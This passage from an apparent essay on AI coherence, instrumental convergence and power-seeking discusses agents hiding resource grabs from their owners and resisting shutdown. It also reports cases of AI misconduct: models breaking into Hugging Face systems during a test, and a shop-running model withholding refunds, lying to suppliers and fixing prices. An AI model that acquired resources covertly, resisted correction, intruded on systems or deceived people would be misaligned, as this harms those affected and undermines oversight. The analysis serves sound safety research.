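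The drawback is a strange attitude to risk. A trader whose profits are already worth 95 can gain at most another 5, so it will refuse any further trade with more than a 0.25 per cent chance of a breach. It also adds up its breaches, so it would commit one to avoid committing five others.

Huemer prefers to give every reason a finite weight and put no upper limit on benefits, so that a large enough benefit can outweigh any rule. A reason of weight W that applies with probability p then counts for p × W. Tarsney thinks that giving duties finite weights removes most of what made them distinctive. Both seem right about what they describe. An agent can keep absolute rules without being money-pumped, especially if it looks ahead, but the tidiest ways of making those rules coherent under risk also make them more like aims about outcomes.

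### An engine that considers only legal moves

A chess program can be extremely capable while confining itself to a small task. A typical engine plays far better than any human, yet it chooses only among legal moves and never tries to break into its opponent's computer or distract the opponent with insults. It can also use its time efficiently, dividing ninety minutes among its moves as Robert divides his hospital's budget, so that an extra second on any move would raise its chance of winning by the same amount.

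Like the chess engine, Omohundro's chess robot aims to win at chess, but it also robs banks. Whether the engine would rob banks if it had more freedom depends on what keeps its behaviour narrow now.

A game-playing engine may act narrowly only because it has few options. Suppose it would use any means to win, but can only output legal moves. If someone adds a command that replaces the opponent with a weaker program, the engine will use it as soon as it can predict the effect, even though its aim hasn't changed. Even a short list of options doesn't guarantee narrow effects, because an engine that knew its opponent was a tired human could choose legal moves that prolonged the game to wear them down.

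To do that, it would have to model people. An engine that models only the board can't plan to exhaust anyone, however strongly it pursues winning. But this limit is a weak safeguard if the system keeps learning. A model of the board predicts everything the engine observes as long as its moves have no other observable effects. If its records show that opponents blunder more often at night, learning about tiredness will improve its predictions of their moves.

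The engine's aim could also be narrow, such as winning this game against this opponent by good play. It could then understand exactly what the extra command does and still move a knight instead, because beating a substitute wouldn't achieve that aim. Winning by exhausting a tired opponent wouldn't achieve it either.

In ordinary games, all three engines might play the same moves and manage their time equally well. One way to tell them apart is to offer to sell them the extra command. An engine whose goal is to win by any means should pay for it once it understands what the command does, while an engine whose goal is to win by good play should pay nothing. An owner who plans to connect the engine to the internet needs to know which goal it has, and can't find out from how efficiently it plays chess.

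### The letter of a rule and its purpose

The law-abiding trader's design keeps it from breaking the law, but doesn't make it uninterested in cheating or give it any interest in what the law is for. For example, an exchange might forbid orders for more than 10,000 shares so that no single trader can suddenly move the price. The trader could still move the price without breaking the rule by sending ten orders for 9,999 shares within a second.

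Better planning makes this worse. Suppose the rules as worded allow a thousand trades, the most profitable of which defeats the rules' purpose. A trader that picked one trade at random each day would make that trade about once in a thousand days, while a perfect planner would make it every day.

Barrington accepts that a system with duties will be motivated to find loopholes in them. A rule against killing, for instance, might lead a system to make people so miserable that they killed themselves. His proposal for AI systems that people can switch off carries the same risk. The system he imagines would prefer that nobody press its shutdown button, but it has a duty not to interfere with the button and another to obey it. If "interfere" covered only touching the button, the system could keep people from pressing it by hiding bad news from them.

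Barrington also describes a design in which one part proposes the most rewarding acts and another vetoes those with an unacceptable risk of breaching a duty. The proposer learns not to suggest acts that the vetoer will reject, but it could also learn in this way which harmful acts the vetoer misses. He therefore says that designers must specify duties precisely and make sure that the system learns them.

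An agent could avoid many loopholes by caring about the purpose of its rules as well as their wording. In Barrington's model, whatever makes an act a breach of duty should usually also make its outcome worse. An agent that found a way around the rule against killing would still count the deaths as bad. But if it gave the deaths only finite weight, a large enough benefit could outweigh them.

The trader could instead exclude every trade that it expects to defeat a rule's purpose, as well as those the wording forbids. That would be another side constraint, whereas a trader that pursued steady prices as an outcome might break the exchange's rule whenever a huge order would calm the market. The constrained trader would sometimes be unsure what a rule was for, so it would need a limit on the risk of getting this wrong, with the difficulties that such limits bring.

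A driver who slows down only at speed cameras has a reason to learn where they are, but a driver who slows down to avoid hitting a child has no use for a road without cameras. An agent that cares about a rule's purpose in this way wouldn't look for loopholes, though it might still break the rule by mistake. If splitting the order would have earned $250, a trader that cares about the purpose of the exchange's rule finishes the day with $250 less than one that follows only the wording, but it hasn't wasted that money by its own preferences.

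## From not wasting resources to acquiring them

The trader gave up $250 to respect the purpose of a rule. An agent with a use for the money and no such rule would have no reason to give it up, and might also take whatever else it could get. Whether it would take more depends on how three habits are connected: not wasting resources, using them well, and acquiring more of them.

Suppose a program has to tell an engineer whether a bridge design has a dangerous fault. Its owner gives it an allowance of compute units, each enough for one check of the design. The program avoids waste if, unlike the victim of a money pump, it never gives up a unit for nothing. It uses its compute well if it runs the checks most likely to settle the question. It acquires more if it asks for, buys or steals units beyond its allowance. The first two involve only the program's own compute, but acquiring more can involve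 other people's.

Let V(R) be the best result, by the agent's own preferences, that it can expect from R units of a resource. An agent that throws a unit away falls from V(R) to V(R − 1), and one that spends badly gets less than V(R) from its R units. An agent that turns down a free unit stays at V(R) when it could have had V(R + 1). If V is still rising, the refusal costs it

V(R + 1) − V(R),

which is exactly what it would lose by accepting the unit and then paying it to a trader for nothing.

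An agent that has R units of a resource and refuses a free extra unit isn't being money-pumped, because no trader can profit from the refusal and the agent ends up no poorer than it began. But the agent prefers R + 1 units to R. If designers have trained a system to avoid giving away resources for nothing, it would be odd for it to keep refusing free ones.

In the bridge example, suppose each check halves the chance of a wrong answer. Then V(R) = 1 − 1/2^R, and one more unit raises V by 1/2^(R+1).

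| Units of compute | Chance of a wrong answer | Improvement from one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 64 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 19 | 1 in 524,288 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

The improvement soon becomes tiny but never reaches zero. Accepting a free unit therefore always helps the program, even though its only goal is one correct answer about one bridge.

Getting more units usually has a downside. Suppose the owner allots five, and each attempt to get another carries a 1 in 1,000 risk that the owner notices and shuts the program down before it answers. The program keeps trying as long as the improvement from another unit outweighs the risk, so it stops at nine units. If it gets better at hiding and the risk falls to 1 in 1 million, it stops at 19.

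By comparison, another program's goal is to check as many bridges as possible. Each new unit lets it check one more bridge, but a shutdown would prevent it from checking any. It stops acquiring units at about 1,000 under the higher risk and at about a million under the lower one.

Using resources more efficiently can make the single-bridge program less inclined to acquire them. If it learns to run two checks per unit, its original five units are enough for ten checks, and at a risk of 1 in 1,000 it no longer tries to get more. The program that counts bridges can learn the same thing and check twice as many bridges, but it still acquires units until it has about 1,000.

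Omohundro had good reason, then, to list efficiency and acquisition as separate drives. His 2008 paper sets out to correct the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. In a later article, he adds that systems will seek resources early, because they can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. An agent that only uses its resources efficiently has no such reason to keep any from others.

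### Where the link breaks

An agent has a reason to get another unit only if the value it adds, V(R + 1) − V(R), outweighs all the downsides of getting it, including effort, delay and risk. Robert used the same rule to move dollars between hospital programmes, but here it applies to dollars he doesn't yet have.

The improvement can be zero. The agent that needed ten hours of compute and had a hundred could gain nothing from another hour. When V is flat, the agent has no reason to acquire more, but it also has no reason to refuse, so it may still take an hour that someone else needed. V is also rarely completely flat if the agent can never be certain that it has succeeded. An agent that wants to use as few resources as possible, an exception mentioned in the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, fails at its goal by using more.

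A side constraint can rule out some ways of acquiring resources. For example, a program that won't steal compute may still buy it. Such a constraint therefore changes how an agent acquires resources more reliably than it changes how many it tries to acquire.

An agent can also lose more by acquiring resources than it gains. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to develop advanced technology or hoard resources, the milk would arrive later.

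Finally, an agent may care only about its present act. If a robot wants only to make its next movement correctly, compute that arrives afterwards is worthless to it. Extra compute is also worthless to an agent that wants only to answer the present question truthfully and already knows the answer. But an agent that wants to give as many truthful answers as possible could use all the compute it can get.

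### Taking from a region the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives exact conditions under which an agent will take resources from a place it doesn't care about. In the paper's model, the universe consists of regions, and the agent chooses an action in every region at each step. Some actions use up resources, and others produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same value to all of that region's final states.

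They call a plan for a region a cheap lunch if it yields new resources and loses none permanently, as when solar panels produce more energy than it took to make them. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan takes the resources. For every best plan to take them, the resources must also raise V, meaning that they let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them.

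The toy universe consists of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in a garden that contains four 0s, and doesn't care about a wood that also contains four bits. It starts with no energy.

| Bits burned in the wood | Most 1s it can have in the garden |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
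| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

If the agent leaves the wood alone, it has to burn two bits of the garden to change the other two. Its best plan is to burn the whole wood. An agent that wanted only two 1s would not need to burn the wood, but it would not object to doing so.

An agent that cares a little about the wood may still burn some of it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent will take something from a region if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's final state could matter to it. Burning the wood gains this agent two points, so if the wood's condition can make a difference of only one point, every best plan takes something from the wood. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise conclude that a sufficiently powerful agent with no preferences about the region where people live would trade with those people only while trade brought it more than force.

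The proof assumes that the agent values only final states, so it doesn't cover agents like the law-abiding trader, which cares how it gets its profits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also admit that their agent is more or less omniscient, and that their model can't predict when a real system with limited abilities would begin to behave like this.

### How many possible aims favour more options

A theorem about one kind of agent doesn't show how common that kind is among the agents people could build. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, approaches this question by counting reward functions, which assign a number to each state an agent can visit. He proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation.

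For example, an agent must choose between a left-hand corridor that leads to one room and a right-hand corridor that leads to three, and it can't turn back. If four different rewards are assigned to the four rooms, one to each, the best room is on the right in three quarters of the possible arrangements. If the right-hand corridor led to nine rooms, the figure would be nine tenths.

Turner extends the result beyond agents that always choose the best option to retargetable decision rules, meaning those that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their settings. Suppose an agent finds the best of the four rooms 70 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin to choose a corridor. Averaged over all arrangements of the rewards, it goes right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675. Even an agent that looks for the worst room goes right in three quarters of the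 arrangements. An agent that always turns left isn't retargetable, because rearranging the rewards never changes what it does.

Coherence therefore contributes little to this tendency, since an agent that often makes mistakes can show it too. But the result depends on giving equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards. If a developer always puts the reward in the left-hand room, an agent that follows the reward goes left, no matter how many other assignments would have sent it right.

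Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the argument more generally. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. He then imagines an expected-utility maximiser with a random utility function. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

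If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and compute can extend an agent's range in this way, though he admits that supposing they help with every goal takes quite a bit of idealisation.

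The stronger result applies even to an agent with a bounded aim. When a new position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent can't already be certain of any outcome, so it still has some chance of failure to remove. The bridge program is in this situation at every level of compute.

Many choices can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Lever A lets the agent rule out one and makes the other three equally likely. Lever B lets it raise one outcome to a probability of one half and leaves the others at one sixth each. Tarsney compares two kinds of agent.

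| | Chance of a good outcome with lever A | Chance of a good outcome with lever B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses A, and the agent that is hard to please chooses B. We can't say which lever gives an agent more of the power it would want without knowing something about its aims. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

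He thinks the prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome would serve almost any aim. Where many powerful agents check one another, seeking power is risky and rules out other possibilities, such as a quiet private life. More power for one agent also needn't mean less for others. For example, if friends ordering pizza would each happily accept whatever any of the others suggested, each friend has complete control over the toppings.

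Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but he says he is sceptical of the argument that the threat of exploitation will make AI systems do so. His results therefore concern what follows if a system already maximises expected utility over final outcomes, and don't repair the earlier steps of the money-pump argument. He adds that an agent might intrinsically dislike seeking power, so no prediction about power could be certain. But he thinks that if we know nothing about its aims, we have no more reason to expect this dislike than an attraction to power.

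### Gallow's doubts

Gallow argues that even if more resources would be valuable for an agent to have, it doesn't follow that the agent will try to get them. Some people answer that getting them will cost a superintelligent system very little. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so saying the costs will be low already assumes something about the agent's desires.

Gallow tests the prediction on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. He finds that the fact that an action would gain Sia resources is no reason to give better than even odds that she will choose it. He does find that random desires make her somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, to preserve her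 desires, and to choose actions that give her more choices later.

A preference for more choices later need not imply a preference for resources, because acquiring them has other consequences. If Sia acquires a mine, she also digs up a hillside, makes enemies and spends years on the project. If her desires are random, she is as likely to dislike these consequences as to like them. Tarsney similarly accepts that most real choices close off some possibilities that other choices leave open.

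One reader objects that real desires aren't random in Gallow's sense, because an agent will probably value similar worlds in similar ways. The bridge program, for example, cares about a correct answer and is indifferent to hillsides, so extra compute matters to it only as a means to that answer. In the discussion of his draft, Gallow asks critics who reject his distribution of desires to say which one they would use instead. That is a fair request, and it makes the forecast depend on what people build. Gallow suggests that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random, though he sets this point aside for the sake of argument.

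### A narrow goal that was enough for harm

OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, during a test with some safeguards switched off, its models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to pass. The company described this as going to extreme lengths for a rather narrow goal. Nobody knows whether the models wanted to pass for its own sake, or wanted anything at all. But the incident is the best evidence so far that a system can do serious harm while pursuing a small result, without any plan to expand indefinitely.

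Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. This suggests that the bridge example offers only limited reassurance. The bridge program gains less from each new check because it already has a good answer. An agent that is still looking for its first answer may have the same chance of success on each new attempt, however many have failed. In that case, the value of trying again doesn't fall until the agent succeeds, even though its aim is bounded.

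The agents weren't efficient either. Many already had answers the test would have accepted, and further effort didn't raise their scores. An agent can therefore acquire a lot of resources without using them efficiently. If these agents had known their answers were good enough, greater efficiency would have made them stop sooner.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that could be useful for many purposes, while others refused to take part. Their behaviour was less uniform than one would expect from a theorem about a single perfect agent. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise computer systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the setup and safeguards that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

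### What a bounded aim still limits

A bounded aim can limit how long an agent has a use for resources. If the bridge program must answer by this evening, it gains nothing from solar panels that take a year to pay for themselves. Omohundro argues for acquiring resources early because the system can then use them for longer, but this reason is also weak when the work is nearly over. An aim can be small and still have no end, however. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* includes a superintelligence that just wants to keep a single button pressed among its examples of agents that might share the same useful strategies. Something could always dislodge the button tomorrow, so this agent might keep acquiring protection for as long as it existed.

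A bounded aim does less to limit how many resources a program acquires when the task is harder. Suppose that with R units the program's chance of a wrong answer is 1/R instead of 1/2^R. It then stops at 32 units if each attempt to get another carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of shutdown, and at 1,000 units if the risk is 1 in a million. On harder tasks it could acquire far more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Finding one proof is a bounded aim, but an AI could still have reason to use the whole planet if that much computing improved its chance of success.

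Many programs with small aims can also seek a large amount of resources together. A thousand copies of the original bridge program, each with five units and trying to reach nine, would together try to get 4,000 more units.

A designer can limit scale by penalising acquisition. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, rewards an agent for completing its task but penalises it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. A bridge program that took over a data centre would become able to do many new things, so it would be penalised even if no one noticed. Agents with this penalty behaved more cautiously in Turner's experiments, which used small grid worlds and environments based on the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid. He doesn't claim that the method reliably prevents power-seeking.

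At present, an agent's limited ability can keep harm small even if its aims don't. In early 2026, the evaluation organisation METR examined AI agents in use inside four leading developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made those groups very hard to stop. METR expected this limit to weaken considerably within months. A bounded aim doesn't weaken as a limit when the agent becomes more capable, provided the agent keeps it.

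A bounded aim does less to stop an AI from resisting correction than to stop it from acquiring resources. Tarsney points out that an agent that stays running can usually still do nothing, so it keeps the one option it would have if someone switched it off and normally has others too. Until the bridge program has answered, being switched off would greatly reduce its chance of success. With nine units of compute, it has a 99.8 per cent chance of being right. If there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before it answers, preventing this would raise its chance of success by about ten percentage points, roughly a hundred times as much as a tenth unit of compute would. A program that would gain almost nothing from more compute can therefore still have a strong reason to prevent its owner from switching it off.

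Correction can also mean changing a system's aim. Gallow thinks that even an agent with random desires would have some bias towards preserving them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could let its owner change its aim without being irrational, but their argument doesn't show that it would.

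If the owner can wait until the engineer has a correct answer, the bridge program's aim will then give it no reason to resist being switched off or given another task. Waiting wouldn't help the owner of the program that counts bridges, because that program always has another bridge to check.

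## What competition for money favours

The owner of the bridge program decides how much compute it gets. But if a system has to earn its own compute, every dollar it loses leaves it with less to spend on its goals, and rivals that lose less can outbid it. Competition might therefore favour systems that pursue wealth over systems with other aims, even if coherence alone doesn't. That depends on how often flawed preferences cost money and what happens to the agents that lose it.

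### The price of consistent preferences

On Bales's account, a developer must spend resources to make an agent immune to money pumps, and he doubts that full immunity is worth it. A flaw may do no harm, because an exploiter must know the agent's preferences and be able to offer the right trades. An agent can also lose without an exploiter, as the delivery van did, but he thinks such losses justify only limited immunity.

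An exploiter who finds no flaw can still turn to lies, threats or economic power, so removing one may not save the money. Let q be the chance that someone finds and uses a flaw, L the loss if they do, and r the chance that they would have had no other way to take the money. Removing the flaw is then worth at most

q × r × L.

If q is 1 per cent, r is one half and L is $50,000, the repair is worth $250, which might be less than an engineer charges for an afternoon's work. But repairing a piece of software protects every copy, so with a thousand copies in use the repair would be worth up to $250,000.

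A developer who works to make a system's preferences consistent could put that effort into something else. Teaching the system more about the stock market, for instance, would protect it from better-informed investors, which consistent preferences would not. Consistency also takes computation. An agent that describes the world by thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states to rank. Bales cites arguments that with sufficiently detailed descriptions no agent could maximise expected utility, or even behave as though it did. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because an agent can give up some detail or settle for an approximation.

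He also points to institutions that survive fierce competition without consistent preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are choosing among three sites for a head office.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director has consistent preferences about where the office should be, but the board's majority preferences are circular. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the office is at X and each move costs $100,000, the board could vote to move it to Z, then to Y, then back to X, at a total cost of $300,000.

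A board can avoid this by refusing to reopen a decision it has just made, which works much like the look-back rule. The chair can still determine the result by setting the order of the votes. If the board compares X with Y and then the winner with Z, it chooses Z. If it compares Y with Z first, it chooses X. Bales infers that the flaw does little harm in practice or that majority voting has benefits that outweigh it. He says the same of democracies, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X.

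Greater intelligence may not bring an AI closer to satisfying the axioms either. People violate them, while many animals come close to satisfying them. One possible reason is that an animal that judges food by size and smell has fewer chances to contradict itself than a person who also considers price, health and animal welfare. Bales presents this and the example of the boards as suggestive, not decisive.

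Bales's estimate of the benefits could change as exploiters improve. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) defines good reasoning partly as setting prices from which no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. By a standard like this, which depends on the traders' abilities, a system that is safe among human traders might not be safe among AI traders, which could test it with millions of small offers. Bales himself notes that an exploiter with access to a system's code might have methods that don't work on people.

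Some people who worry about AI predict only that nobody will be able to rely on a system's inconsistency when they need to shut it down, not that the system will be perfectly coherent. Planning for that seems a sensible precaution, but it requires a much weaker claim than the one Bales rejects.

### The play stock market

In 2026, readers of Shah's article on coherence debated an example in which a school class trades on a play stock market. The pupils don't care how much play money they have when the lesson ends, but want the prices to show numbers they find funny, such as 67 and 666. The reader who proposed the example expected such a class to leave large, easy profits for anyone who wanted them. Another replied that the pupils would soon run out of money, and that players with coherent methods would then dominate the trading.

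Suppose the teacher sells shares at $50 and buys them back at $50 at the end of the lesson, and pupils can trade with one another in between. A pupil with $1,000 wants the price to show 67, so she buys every share offered at $67. A classmate buys shares from the teacher and sells them to her. She can afford 14, which cost her $938. The teacher buys them back for $700, so she finishes the lesson with $762 and her classmate has made $238. If balances carry over and she does the same every time, after eleven lessons she has $65 and can't buy a share at $67.

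If five of the ten pupils in the class behave like this and the other five sell to them, the jokers' share of the class's money falls from half to about 3 per cent. Losing the money doesn't make any of the jokers care about it. They haven't been money-pumped either, because each got what she paid for, which was a screen that showed 67 while her money lasted.

The reply is therefore right about who ends up setting the prices, but the pupils' aims haven't changed. The reader who proposed the class replied with a similar point, that the debate about AI is over whether a system will care mainly about outcomes.

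Average behaviour, weighted by money, can change because agents change their aims or because agents with certain aims lose influence. An observer who saw only that average could not tell which had happened. The teacher could find out by giving every pupil a fresh $1,000. Jokers who had only run out of money would immediately start buying at $67 again, while pupils who had come to want money would not.

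Many AI systems run on compute that a company pays for regardless of what the system earns. Market losses can't bankrupt such a system, though they may bankrupt the company. The owner then decides whether to retrain the system, replace it or keep paying.

### Which traders survive

The reply about the play market also included the claim that random differences between traders are enough to move a market towards coherence, even if nobody in it wants to be coherent. The economist Armen Alchian made a similar argument in his 1950 article *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road it was could predict where people would still be travelling, although no traveller had planned anything. An observer might even credit the travellers on that road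 with foresight.

Alchian thought that profits select firms in much the same way. A firm survives if it makes a profit, and to do that it only has to do better than its actual rivals, not as well as possible. Firms can also change by copying successful rivals or by trial and error, so his account covers both adaptation and replacement. But the need for petrol doesn't select for any particular reason for travelling. On the right road, someone going to a wedding can get as far as someone who wants to collect as much petrol as possible.

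Lawrence Blume and David Easley formalised the idea in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). In their model, traders repeatedly invest in assets whose payoffs depend on chance, and each follows its own rule for how much to save and how to divide its savings among the assets. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time can illustrate their results. Three traders start with $100 each and bet all their money on every toss, and whatever they put on the winning side doubles.

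| Share bet on heads | Share bet on tails | Money after six heads and four tails |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | $122 |
| 90% | 10% | $5 |
| 100% | 0% | $0 |

The third trader knows the true odds and wants to maximise its expected wealth. An expected-utility maximiser with that aim should bet everything on heads, since this raises expected wealth by 20 per cent per toss, more than any other division of its money. After ten tosses its expected wealth is $619, but it has a 0.6 per cent chance of holding $102,400 and otherwise has nothing. A coherent, well-informed agent can therefore be ruined in a market if it aims only to maximise expected wealth.

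Blume and Easley found that if all traders save at the same rate, the one that divides its money in proportion to the true probabilities comes to dominate. Someone who valued every doubling of wealth equally, whether from $1 to $2 or from $1 million to $2 million, would invest this way. They concluded that rational investment rules can fail and that rules with no rational basis can survive.

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they let traders choose how much to save. The main result needs several assumptions. Traders maximise expected utility over time, total resources stay within fixed limits, and having almost nothing to consume is so bad that every trader goes to great lengths to avoid it. Traders can also buy and sell claims on every possible event, which economists call complete markets. When the same kind of chance event repeats independently, each trader then has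 a survival score:

ln β − Σ p(s) · ln[p(s) / b(s)].

β is the weight a trader gives to the next period relative to the present one, p(s) is the true probability of result s, and b(s) is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero when the trader's beliefs are right and grows as they get worse. A trader with a lower score than a rival eventually loses almost all its share of consumption. For the same coin, three traders might score as follows.

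| Patience (β) | Believed chance of heads | Survival score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | −0.051 |
| 0.97 | 65% | −0.036 |
| 0.97 | 70% | −0.053 |

The second trader has mistaken beliefs but is patient enough to drive out the first anyway. The third is as patient as the second, but its beliefs are so mistaken that it would lose to the first.

The score depends on how patient traders are and how accurate their beliefs are, not on what they want to consume, whether that is yachts or candles for a shrine. Under these assumptions, their attitudes to risk don't affect survival either, though they can if the economy grows without limit. When traders can't insure against every event, one that is too optimistic about its investments may save more than one with accurate beliefs, and drive it out of the market.

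The 2006 result also can't show that competition produces expected-utility maximisers, because everyone in the model is one from the start. It shows which of them would keep their wealth.

### Saving for one observatory

Suppose two traders each have $1 million and earn 5 per cent a year. One wants as much wealth as possible. The other wants to build an observatory in a hundred years' time and, since it can't tell what that will cost, saves everything until then. After a hundred years each has $131.5 million. The two make the same investments until the second trader hires a builder, so no market could have favoured either over the other before then.

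Other narrow or rule-based aims do cost something along the way.

| What the trader does | Money after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Reinvests everything | $131.5 million |
| Spends $10,000 a year to keep one lighthouse lit | $105.4 million |
| Refuses dishonest trades, and so earns 4.5% a year | $81.6 million |
| Gives away 1% of its wealth every year | $48.1 million |

The lighthouse-keeper's wealth settles at about four fifths of the wealth-seeker's, because the cost of the lighthouse stays the same while the keeper's wealth grows. The honest trader and the donor fall further behind every year. All of them are still far richer than they were at the start, so they all survive if survival means being able to pay their bills. But if they are bidding for something scarce, such as the only land next to a power station, relative wealth matters, and the honest trader may lose to the wealth-seeker.

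Competition can therefore disadvantage an agent with a side constraint, but only to the extent that the constraint lowers its returns. The honest trader earns as much as the wealth-seeker if fines cancel out the profits from dishonest trades, and more if customers pay extra to deal with someone they trust.

A bounded aim has a different weakness, because an agent that finishes its task may have no further use for money and stop earning it. Agents whose aims never end will then hold a growing share of the money. A market can therefore favour open-ended aims by changing which agents are still trading, but this doesn't turn the observatory-builder into a wealth-seeker.

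The greediest people don't seem to end up with everything. In an online discussion of coherence, one commenter observed that few people try to maximise their wealth at death, and that these few don't appear to control most of the world's resources. People who care somewhat about money seemed to do about as well as those who care about nothing else, and still had time for leisure. No figures back this impression, but it fits the economists' models, in which saving matters regardless of the reason for it.

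### AI systems running shops

Early tests of AI systems in business give some idea of what costs them money. For about a month in early 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under the name Claudius, it chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers by chat, while people restocked the fridge. Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

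Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. After a customer asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked up on metal cubes, quoted prices without doing any research, and sold the cubes at a loss. Customers talked it into discount codes and free goods. It also gave Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

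Claudius lost money because customers persuaded it to be generous and it misjudged what its goods were worth. The return of the discounts is the closest thing here to circular preferences, but nobody led Claudius through a series of swaps that its own preferences recommended. A shopkeeper with consistent preferences and the same poor information would also have lost money on the cubes.

Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please. If Claudius preferred pleasing customers to making a profit, selling the cubes cheaply may have served its preferences well, even though its owner lost money.

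In a second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and gave Claudius better tools, including records of what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also appointed another AI agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled.

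Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. The company changed the model and the tools together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But the known repairs gave the agent better information and rules to follow, and none involved finding and breaking a cycle in its preferences. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, journalists still persuaded the agent to give away its stock, and the business lost hundreds of dollars.

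Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an AI agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Some suppliers overcharge, deliveries go wrong and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported an average of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

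The agent, which was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. When several agents competed in another version of the test, it organised a price-fixing agreement and sent rivals to expensive suppliers while keeping the good ones to itself. The model seems to have realised that it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with real customers.

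The model's profits and dishonesty rose together, but the dishonesty may explain only part of the profits. By its own estimate, the model saved hundreds of dollars by avoiding refunds, while it finished more than $2,500 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Lying to suppliers may have gained it more than avoiding refunds did, and better planning probably helped too. Neither the dishonesty nor the planning required more coherent preferences. An honest agent that always paid its refunds could have been just as consistent, and would have finished the year with a little less money.

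An owner who compared only the two agents' balances would choose the dishonest one. After several years of real trading, the owner might choose differently, since customers who don't get their refunds can use another machine, and American prosecutors treat price-fixing as a crime.

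## What training on results adds

An owner who keeps the trading agent with the larger bank balance is grading agents by their results. Developers also grade by results when they train a model, but they do it many thousands of times, and the grades change the model. The play stock market could only take money from the pupils who liked funny prices, whereas training might change what a model likes.

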